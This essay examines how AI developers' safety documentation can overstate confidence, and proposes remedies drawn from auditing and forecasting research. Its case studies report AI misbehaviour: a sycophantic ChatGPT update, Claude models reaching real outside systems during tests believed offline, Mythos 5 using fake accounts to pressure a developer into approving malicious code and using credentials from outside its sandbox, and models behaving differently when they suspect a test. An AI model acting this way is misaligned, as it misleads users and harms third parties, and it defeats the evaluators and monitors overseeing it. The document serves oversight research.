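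These figures are values of AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's figures mean that the model would rank 17 to 24 out of 100 such pairs of patients in the wrong order, while the Michigan figure means it would rank 37 in the wrong order.

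The number of patients a hospital would miss depends on the score at which the software raises an alert, so AUROC doesn't show it. At an alert threshold that a hospital might use, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Lobentanzer attributes the difference to choices in the developer's evaluation that can inflate a model's apparent performance. For example, if a developer counts scores calculated after a doctor has ordered antibiotics, the model may look accurate even if it gave no warning beforehand.

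The Epic case is good evidence that a developer's test can differ from the work a model does in use, and hospitals that relied on the published figures had reason to feel misled. But it doesn't show whether Epic's engineers had false confidence in those figures. They may have trusted the figures completely, or known that the figures would be lower in an unfamiliar hospital.

The gap can also depend on definitions. IBM publicised agreement rates as high as 96% between its Watson for Oncology software and a panel of doctors on lung cancer. A later study in Korea found 48.9% agreement for colon cancer, or 65.8% when it also counted treatments that Watson had listed as worth considering. Among patients aged 70 and over, agreement was about 20%. The Korean doctors were treating a different cancer under different guidelines, so their results don't refute IBM's figure, but a Korean hospital that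 expected 96% agreement for colon cancer would have been badly wrong.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update is better evidence of what the developer believed, because the company explained its reasoning in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and praise them regardless of what they say. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and began withdrawing it four days later, after users posted examples of ChatGPT praising bad ideas.

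OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle. Before the launch, its automated tests looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing it as a risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

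The automated tests provided no evidence about sycophancy either way. The user trial may have been misleading, because many people like praise and a flattering model should do well in a trial of what people like. In the terms used earlier for model cards, P(D|F) was probably higher than P(D|not F), so a good result should have made OpenAI slightly more suspicious of this fault. The company had also just started to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later thought had weakened the protection against sycophancy. Users' preference for praise could therefore have both caused the fault and hidden it in the trial.

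This is probably the best public example of a developer giving favourable metrics more weight than contrary evidence it already had. The company's testers were evidently less sure than the people who approved the launch.

But OpenAI wrote its account after the update had failed, when the testers' comments looked more significant than they may have at the time. Their doubts were vague, and a company that delayed every launch over vague doubts would release very little.

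### Tests that Anthropic believed were offline

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models accessed other organisations' real computer systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the open internet.

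Anthropic found three of the incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 test transcripts, and announced them on July 30, 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

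The company mistakenly believed that its tests were isolated. A staff member who described them as offline in a report that spring would have been writing in good faith, and would have written the same sentence if the tests had been isolated. The July search then created a smaller version of the problem, because anyone who took three as the full count was relying on a search that couldn't have found the fourth.

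The documentation did not necessarily cause the mistake. Someone had set up the tests wrongly, and nobody had checked the connection. People might have been just as confident if the instructions had never mentioned the internet.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic similarly disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter of the kind laboratories use to catch dangerous requests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company raised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result, though not above "low". Staff had apparently based the earlier rating on protection that, unknown to them, was partly missing. Of all these cases, this comes closest to false confidence among a developer's own staff. The size of the error is harder to judge, since a gap in one filter may have made little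 difference if other safeguards were working.

### How much AI has sped up Anthropic's research

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic's August report also described the company's internal research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Outsiders could compare this claim with the company's private view.

A doubling in the pace of progress matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects its models' abilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. If AI can speed up the creation of better AI, a laboratory may have less time to notice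 and correct its mistakes.

METR read the private version of the report and published two documents on November 5. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how fast the models were improving. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, sets the public and private wording side by side, and the main estimates compare as follows:

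| Where the estimate appeared | How much faster |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Significantly, but less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's private version | Just under 2 times, probably an overestimate, but possibly more than 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 times |
| METR's analysis of benchmark scores, October | 1.9 times (1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions) |
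| METR's overall judgement, October | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR objected to the public wording mainly because of the third row. A reader who learns that the figure is "less than 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

The estimates are less comparable than they look in the table. Anthropic's public claim was about how much AI speeds up research, while METR's October figures compare the recent pace of improvement with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, then progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7. By this rough estimate, Anthropic's wording could have been literally true even in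 October, though the company would still have told readers less than it knew.

METR had unusually good access for an outside reviewer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try them. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR disclosed that it had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Its stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. As a result, others can't check much of the reasoning behind the estimate of a roughly twofold speedup.

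Anthropic did not dispute the main findings. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In early November, as Cotra notes, the company said in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet its threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

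The private version already discusses the possibility that METR later raised, so this looks less like false confidence than like public wording that was firmer than the view held privately. The report may also have been slightly overconfident, since it described its estimate as more likely too high than too low, and METR's estimates three months later were about the same or higher. But the uncertainty is far too wide to say that this judgement was wrong. Within the company, employees who had read only the public version were the most likely to be misled.

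Anthropic was not alone in expecting less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, though he is surprised that anyone was surprised. If outside evaluators with no product to sell made a similar misjudgement, the rate may have been hard to estimate, whatever the document contained.

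### A correct conclusion with weak evidence

Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, argued that the danger from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary, which matters more when there are few answers.

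METR also doubted that staff could give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It had run a trial in 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks, some with AI tools allowed and some without. Lobentanzer reports that the programmers predicted AI would cut their time by 24%, but the tools made them 19% slower, and afterwards they still believed AI had saved them about 20%. The trial measured their views of their own speed rather than of a model's danger, but it shows that developers can misjudge even whether a system they use helps them.

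METR nevertheless agreed with the report's conclusion. By the time of its review, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model couldn't do research in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

A developer convinced by the February survey would therefore have been right about the model but still falsely confident. Someone looking only for accidents could easily miss this. An argument that happened to lead to the right conclusion about Opus 4.6 could lead to the wrong one about a more capable model, with no warning that it was weak. METR's review gave Anthropic that warning, and METR expected the company to revise the public report.

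### When a model suspects a test

A developer can test for the right danger, report the result honestly and still get a misleading answer if the model recognises the test, an ability called evaluation awareness. The model may behave as the evaluators would like during the test and then act differently in ordinary use. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or an unrealistic response from a software tool may reveal the test.

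An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2% of tasks when it believes they are real, but in only 0.1% when it suspects a test. Its developers run 500 tests:

| Share of tests in which the model suspects a test | Dangerous acts expected in 500 tests | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Under 0.01% |
| Half | About 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | About 1 | 38% |

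In the last row, P(D|F) has risen from almost nothing to 38% with the same test. More than a third of developers with this faulty model would get a perfect result, and most of the others would see only one or two bad runs. Running more tests of the same kind helps less than one would expect, because they still mostly measure how the model behaves when it is suspicious.

The 95% is close to a figure from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. However, considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the model may have behaved the same way even if it had not considered this.

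*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a different measure, which Anthropic had published in the system card for Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read some of the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The results of the two measures are compatible, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested far more often than it acts on the thought.

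Anthropic openly warned that the model's suspicions that it was being tested made its behaviour in real use harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported in November. The limitations section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe." If Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in use than in tests, nobody could fairly accuse its developers of overlooking that possibility.

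It is unclear whether Anthropic allowed enough for the model's suspicion that it was being tested. cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Anthropic rated the risk of misaligned behaviour as low, but readers can't tell how much the caveat affected that rating, because they don't know what it would have been if the model had never suspected a test. A developer could sincerely include such a warning and still rate the risk as if it weren't there.

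During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. It used fake accounts to pressure a software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access. Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed they were being evaluated.

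The same ambiguity affects a result for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. This drop would be very reassuring if the two models had been equally likely to suspect a test.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects that it is being tested. The institute's researchers recreated the July incident in simulations, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated. Its reasons for thinking so were invalid, and it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The tests therefore did not necessarily exaggerate the danger, and the researchers advise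 evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

Their advice implies that a bad result from a suspicious model should still concern anyone reading a system card, but a good result should reassure them less than it used to.

### Predictions that held up

Reporters and evaluators have more reason to write about a gap than about an accurate system card, so these cases can't show how common gaps are. Some published reviews have been favourable. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. The company gave METR an unredacted draft, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supported that assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026)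 found that the later report, on Opus 4.6, generally represented the evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places.

A reviewer's agreement is stronger evidence when the reviewer has seen more than the document. METR's assessment of research acceleration drew on internal data and interviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers working this way can find a bad argument, but they would have had little chance of discovering that a test was connected to the internet.

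The absence of a catastrophe is weak support for these reports, just as 30 years of flying was for the Nimrod. The reports' candour is better evidence. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Risk Report*) was at first sceptical of the series but came to value it because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. The eleven-month classifier gap is known outside the company because a risk report disclosed it, and preparing the report may even have helped uncover the gap.

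### Four kinds of gap

The gaps in these cases fall into four kinds, and the developers' beliefs varied within them:

| Case | Kind of gap | Who found it | Developers' belief at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update | Risk omitted from the tests | Users, then OpenAI | Some testers had doubts; those who approved the launch trusted the metrics |
| Epic sepsis model | Test unlike use | Outside researchers | Unknown |
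| Mythos 5.2 | Test possibly unlike use | Anthropic and the UK institute | They knew of the problem and published it |
| Classifier gap | Claim stronger than its evidence, or out of date | Anthropic | They had not noticed |
| "Offline" cybersecurity tests | Claim stronger than its evidence | Anthropic | They believed the tests were isolated |
| February survey | Claim stronger than its evidence | METR | Probably sincere, and right about the model |
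| Acceleration of research | Claim stronger than its evidence | METR | Privately less certain than the public wording |

Omitted risks are the hardest gaps for developers to spot from a document alone. People at OpenAI knew about sycophancy, but no launch test covered it, so they had no results on it to discuss.

A document can report an accurate number even when the test differs from real use. Epic's figures may well have been correct for the patients and definitions it used. The developer's mistake, if there is one, is to expect the same number elsewhere. Evaluation awareness makes this mistake harder to correct. A developer can find out how one hospital's patients differ from another's, but may not know which features of a test a model detected.

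Documents also go out of date as AI systems change. Anthropic's February report covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it didn't apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out. An employee who remembered only the "very low" rating could have wrongly applied it to the newer model. Descriptions of safeguards can become outdated too. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening in the models tested, some faster than expected. A system card that accurately described a monitor when it was published might overstate what the monitor could catch months later.

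Claims stronger than their evidence are the most varied group. The acceleration estimate could have been reported more accurately using what was already known. An accurate account of the offline tests required checking the network. The February survey needed better evidence, which existed elsewhere by the time of METR's review.

Developers sometimes can't tell afterwards how strong their evidence was, because they didn't keep enough of it. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) scored records of AI agents' runs on whether they held enough detail to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim depended on. Four sets that looked alike on the surface scored between 0.46 and 0.83 out of 1, and none met the conditions for replaying a run with something changed, such as the clues that might reveal a test. The demonstration was small and used existing records. But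 if a laboratory keeps only a pass or fail for each run, nobody can later work out whether the model was behaving well or had recognised the test.

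## How documentation can be made to correct its authors

Users' complaints exposed the flattering ChatGPT update, and Anthropic's staff came across the fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering files for METR. Developers could find such mistakes sooner if they wrote claims that can be proved wrong and had somebody check them. Some of the changes needed only add a sentence to a template, while others take months of outside work. Psychologists and accounting researchers have tested several of these changes, with mixed results. AI researchers have mostly proposed or demonstrated them, and do not yet seem to have measured whether they make developers' beliefs more accurate.

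### Better forms for auditors

Auditors whose forms already contain last year's ratings tend to miss changes in risk. To counter this, Bonner and Majors told half of their auditors that the firm wanted them to get the direction of each change right (up, down or the same) and not to worry about the exact rating. They explained that direction matters because raising a rating helps the team catch errors and lowering one saves hours of unnecessary work.

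| Form | Instruction | Changed risks rated correctly, out of 14 | Unchanged risks rated correctly, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled | No | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Prefilled | Yes | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank | No | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Blank | Yes | 10.11 | 3.89 |

Auditors with prefilled forms caught nearly two more changes when given the instruction, and did no worse on the risks that had stayed the same. The instruction may have helped them more than it helped auditors with blank forms, but the evidence is only suggestive, since chance would produce such a result about 6% of the time. The auditors also averaged just 14 months' experience.

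The wording seems to matter. In a 2018 study, Bonner, Majors and Ritter reminded auditors to be sceptical and not to rely on what they knew from earlier audits. The reminder didn't help, even when they added an example from the task.

A laboratory that writes each system card by editing the last one could ask its staff whether each risk is higher, lower or the same with the new model, and on what evidence. This would add little work. If staff answer "same" to everything, a manager could compare their answers with the list of what changed in the model.

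Replacing the checklist with a story may also help. In *Effects of Stories and Checklist Decision Aids on Knowledge Structure Development* (2018), Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues gave some people a traditional fraud checklist and others a one-page account of a real fraud case that the American securities regulator had pursued. Novices who read the stories organised their knowledge of fraud more like experts. In a second experiment, auditors who read stories also made judgements closer to those of experts. One of the Big Four firms changed its fraud training as a result, according to a later summary, *Fraud Risk Assessment* (2022).

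Developers could read a one-page account of a real AI failure before they fill in the risk section of a model card. This might make their risk assessments more like an expert's, but that is a good sign only where experts are usually right, and nobody has much experience of how advanced AI systems fail. A vivid account might also make developers look mainly for a repeat of the same failure.

Lowe and Reckers's 2000 decision aid made auditors stricter by having them imagine the harm their approval could cause. *Strategi Foresight untuk Mengubah Perspektif Ex Ante ke Perspektif Ex Post* (Narsa, 2011) used the same scenario with 206 Indonesian accounting students. Some imagined only a bad outcome, such as a lawsuit, while others considered both good and bad outcomes. A comparison group learned that things had gone badly. The aids moved students' decisions towards those of the comparison group,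 and the students gave bad news more weight than good. *The Effectiveness of Foresight Decision Aids and Hindsight Strategy* (Narsa, 2013) reported a similar shift among auditors in a study with 282 participants.

People who know that something went wrong tend to exaggerate how predictable it was, so a judgement that matches theirs may not be accurate. Imagining a disaster could make developers more cautious about safe models as well as dangerous ones. The exercise would help most where developers start out too confident.

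Redesigning a form can also make judgement worse. Auditors judged fraud risk less well when they rated a fraud's likelihood and size separately, and *How Fraud Risk Decomposition Affects Auditors' Fraud Risk Assessments* (Simon, Smith and Zimbelman, 2020) reports the same effect in experiments outside auditing. A company that adds separate columns for likelihood and size to its risk template should therefore test the change before assuming that more detail will help.

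### Forecasts written before the results

A team can test its own confidence by writing down probabilities before it has any results. Each claim needs a definition of failure, a deadline and a probability. For example, a team might write that there is a 95% chance its coding agent will not delete a customer's files without permission in its first 90 days. Team members should choose their probabilities separately and store them where nobody can edit them later.

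The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of claims, f is the probability the team assigned to a claim, and o is 1 if the claim held and 0 if it failed. A perfect score is 0. A team that answers 50% every time scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

Suppose a team makes ten claims of "no serious failure", gives each a 95% chance of holding, and sees three fail. Each claim that held adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and each that failed adds (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. The score is

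(7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.2725

which is slightly worse than if the team had answered 50% throughout. Forecasts of 70% would have scored 0.21.

The difference of 0.0625 is the penalty for overconfidence. It equals (0.95 − 0.70)², the squared gap between what the team forecast and how often its claims held. The remaining 0.21 reflects the team's failure to tell strong claims from weak ones. If it had given 90% to the seven claims that held and 40% to the three that failed, it would have scored 0.055. The team should therefore lower its confidence levels next time and look for something the three failed claims had in common that it could have noticed earlier.

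Ten claims are enough here to cast doubt on the team's 95% figure. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of holding, three or more would fail only about 1% of the time. But ten claims are too few to show what figure the team should have given, because seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

Ten claims can also make an overconfident team look well calibrated. Suppose a team is 95% confident in each claim, but its claims hold only 85% of the time. It still has about a 54% chance of seeing at most one failure in ten claims. With 100 claims, it should expect 15 failures instead of five, which would be hard to miss.

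Claims about one model are rarely independent, so ten of them are an even smaller sample than they seem. If three claims rely on the same sandbox and it has a hole, all three may be wrong. A team could collect forecasts faster by predicting the results of individual tests, which arrive within days. But a team that is well calibrated about tests may not be well calibrated about how customers will use the model.

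How a question asks for a probability can affect the answer. Van Rinsum and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which auditors judged fraud better with an aid that framed probabilities as frequencies. A documentation template could ask, "Out of 100 models with test results like these, how many would have a serious failure?"

*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) reviewed evidence from several fields on whether experts can judge safety risks. It concluded that experts' estimates plausibly deserve special weight only when they concern local causes the experts understand well. Good methods for eliciting and combining experts' estimates can help, but the review found no evidence that complicated formulas for combining them beat simple ones. An engineer's 95% may therefore carry some information about a file-permission bug but very little about whether a model will pursue hidden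 goals.

Forecasting could become a formality if managers reward good scores. A team can get a good score by predicting with 99% confidence that its model will not do things no model does. It can also improve its score by not looking for failures, since claims nobody checks appear to have held. Someone outside the team should therefore choose some of the claims and judge whether they proved true.

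### Estimating what the list leaves out

A risk list could end with an estimate of how many future failures will match none of its entries. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people will guess too low, so the team needs a better method than intuition.

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two people can estimate how many risks they have missed in a similar way if they write their lists separately. Suppose one engineer lists 20 risks, a colleague from another team lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The colleague found half of the first engineer's risks. If the colleague also found half of all the risks, there are 30 in total. The two lists cover 25 different risks, so about five are missing.

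The true number of risks is probably higher, because people from the same company tend to think of the same ones. The estimate also gives every risk equal weight, though one missing risk may matter more than all the others. Even so, the exercise takes two people only an afternoon, and a small overlap would show them that their lists are far from complete.

The company can check its estimate as incidents arrive. If four of a year's 12 incidents match no entry on the list, the company should assume when it writes the next list that about a third of failures will be new. Someone has to judge matches strictly, since an entry such as "makes mistakes" would cover every incident and make the list look complete.

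The argument for a model's safety may itself be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, propose that risk assessments allow for this, citing the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent case in which an accepted safety claim failed in operation. In simplified form, the calculation is

overall risk = (1 − d) × p + d × q

where p is the claimed risk, d is the chance that the argument for it is wrong, and q is the risk if it is wrong. Say that a laboratory claims a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, that its argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that the risk would then be one in 100. The overall risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a bad argument.

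Bishop and colleagues recommend gathering separate evidence for a weaker fallback claim. If the laboratory could show that the risk would be at most one in 10,000 even if its main argument failed, the overall figure would drop to about two in a million. The bound also improves as a system operates without accidents or surprises. AI developers can rely on such a record less than aircraft makers can, because they may replace a model within months and its successor may fail in new ways.

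The formula's weak point is the estimate of d. A developer with false confidence will choose a low number, and the result will be reassuring and falsely precise. The team can check its estimate against its own record. If three of its ten previous claims failed, it would need a good reason to put d at 1%.

### Explanations that can fail a test

Writing an explanation may lower people's confidence only slightly, so a useful template would require authors to explain step by step how a behaviour arises, and then test whether they can use that explanation.

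In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) present a procedure for people who approve AI systems to check their own understanding. They argue that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system, but that this may no longer hold when people work under time pressure and AI can write a coherent argument for them. The decision-maker therefore completes a "personal understanding statement", a small safety case for the claim "my understanding is sufficient". It also records what the person doesn't understand and whether it matters.

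The evidence for the statement comes from five abilities. These invented tasks show how a company could test them in a director who has to approve a coding agent:

| Ability | Task |
|---|---|
| Explain | Describe, step by step, what happens when the agent tries to open a forbidden file |
| Reason | Work out which safeguards still operate if the monitoring model goes offline |
| Predict | Forecast the results of ten new test runs before seeing them |
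| Challenge | Give the best reason to think that the sandbox leaks |
| Revise | Decide what changes if a customer connects the agent to the internet |

The method also includes a search for "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are untrue but accurate enough for the decision at hand. "The filter blocks dangerous requests" might be one. If the filter misses 2% of them, the sentence may be accurate enough for a shopping assistant but not for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

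Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They played the roles themselves and found that the analysis led them to change the imagined system as well as the argument. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet tried them on anyone. Bloomfield also helped develop the safety-case framework that the method builds on, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

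The method takes a lot of work, and a busy director could have a language model draft the statement too. Asking the questions aloud would make this harder and show whether the director can answer a follow-up question, something a finished document doesn't show.

### Reasons the argument may be wrong

Asking people why they might be wrong can improve their judgement. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. Those who wrote down a reason their answer might be wrong became better calibrated. Writing down a supporting reason made no such difference, and safety arguments normally consist of supporting reasons.

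A specific question also works better than a general appeal. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies about whether it deters murder. Participants still favoured studies that agreed with them when told to be fair, but not when asked whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite. A developer could ask of any good test result, "Would we have trusted this test if the model had failed it?"

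In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the technique in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010), in which 178 people assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than critiquing it or listing pros and cons did. The researchers measured only confidence, so the result can't show whether a premortem made people more accurate.

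Asking for too many objections can backfire. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reports that people who had to think of ten ways a past event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely, while people who had to think of only two did not. Finding ten was difficult, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. A template with ten blank lines for objections might therefore leave developers more confident than one with two.

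Structured methods can also fail. Intelligence agencies teach analysts to use a grid to compare each piece of evidence with several rival explanations. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts trained in this method were slightly less accurate than untrained colleagues. Adjusting analysts' probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across several people, cut errors by more than half. A team with an hour to spare may gain more from averaging separate estimates than from filling in a grid.

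In safety cases, engineers call a specific reason to doubt the argument a "defeater". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how a team can gather evidence on each defeater and either refute it, or uphold it and change the argument or the AI system. The team can also accept a defeater as a residual risk. The safety case remains incomplete until the team has refuted or accepted every defeater it knows of. Because AI safety teams work under time pressure, the paper also proposes a way to decide which defeaters to address first.

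A list of defeaters, meaning doubts that could undermine a safety claim, is stricter than a list of limitations at the end of a system card. A team could write "the model may have recognised the test" in a limitations section and leave its risk rating unchanged. If the team lists the same doubt as a defeater, somebody has to produce evidence that the model did not recognise the test, run a better test, or sign a statement that the company will release the model despite the doubt.

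Teams could evade this by listing only doubts they can easily refute, or by accepting every difficult one as residual. A reviewer could count the doubts that led to a change. If a team has refuted or accepted 60 doubts and upheld none, either its argument is unusually good or the team isn't trying to find flaws in it.

### Testing by someone other than the author

People who did not write an argument have less reason to defend it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, reports an outside review of a safety case published by Google DeepMind. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Causing such harm would require both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert, and DeepMind used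 tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They first read it independently and noted their concerns, then went through it element by element. They also worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm and built counter-arguments.

The reviewers found examples that weaken the claim about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both failures happened without expert stealth, because ordinary controls failed to stop one bad change.

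Both examples were accidents, so they don't show how easily someone could cause similar damage on purpose without getting caught. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the $1 billion threshold for severe harm, which the reviewers had to choose themselves because DeepMind's paper did not define the term.

The reviewers also examined DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but they found only a short argument by analogy. An author who knows what evidence a label is supposed to describe can easily overlook how little of it the document contains.

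A review corrects the authors only if they respond to it. DeepMind only clarified its main claim at the start and had the chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had written it as research. METR had more access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports.

Outside review becomes a formality when the reviewer checks only procedure, because that check can find a skipped step but not a badly chosen test. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to commission a review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its policy's main procedural commitments.

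A smaller developer can't spare four person-months for every model. It could instead have an engineer from another team try to refute the two or three claims that the decision depends on most. An engineer who reports to the head of the product might be too lenient, as with the auditors hired by management.

### Results that would have changed the decision

Before running a test, a team can write down which result would make it delay the release. It can then calculate in a minute how likely the test is to produce that result. Suppose the team would delay if its coding agent took a dangerous action in 2% of tasks, and it plans to run 20 tasks. An agent with that failure rate would still have a 67% chance of taking no dangerous actions in the test. With 150 tasks, the chance falls to about 5%.

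The written threshold also lets anyone see if the team changes the rule after seeing the results, for example by deciding that some of the agent's failures "don't count". The team may have a good reason, such as a bug in the test. A threshold can still be a formality if the team sets it where any plausible model would pass.

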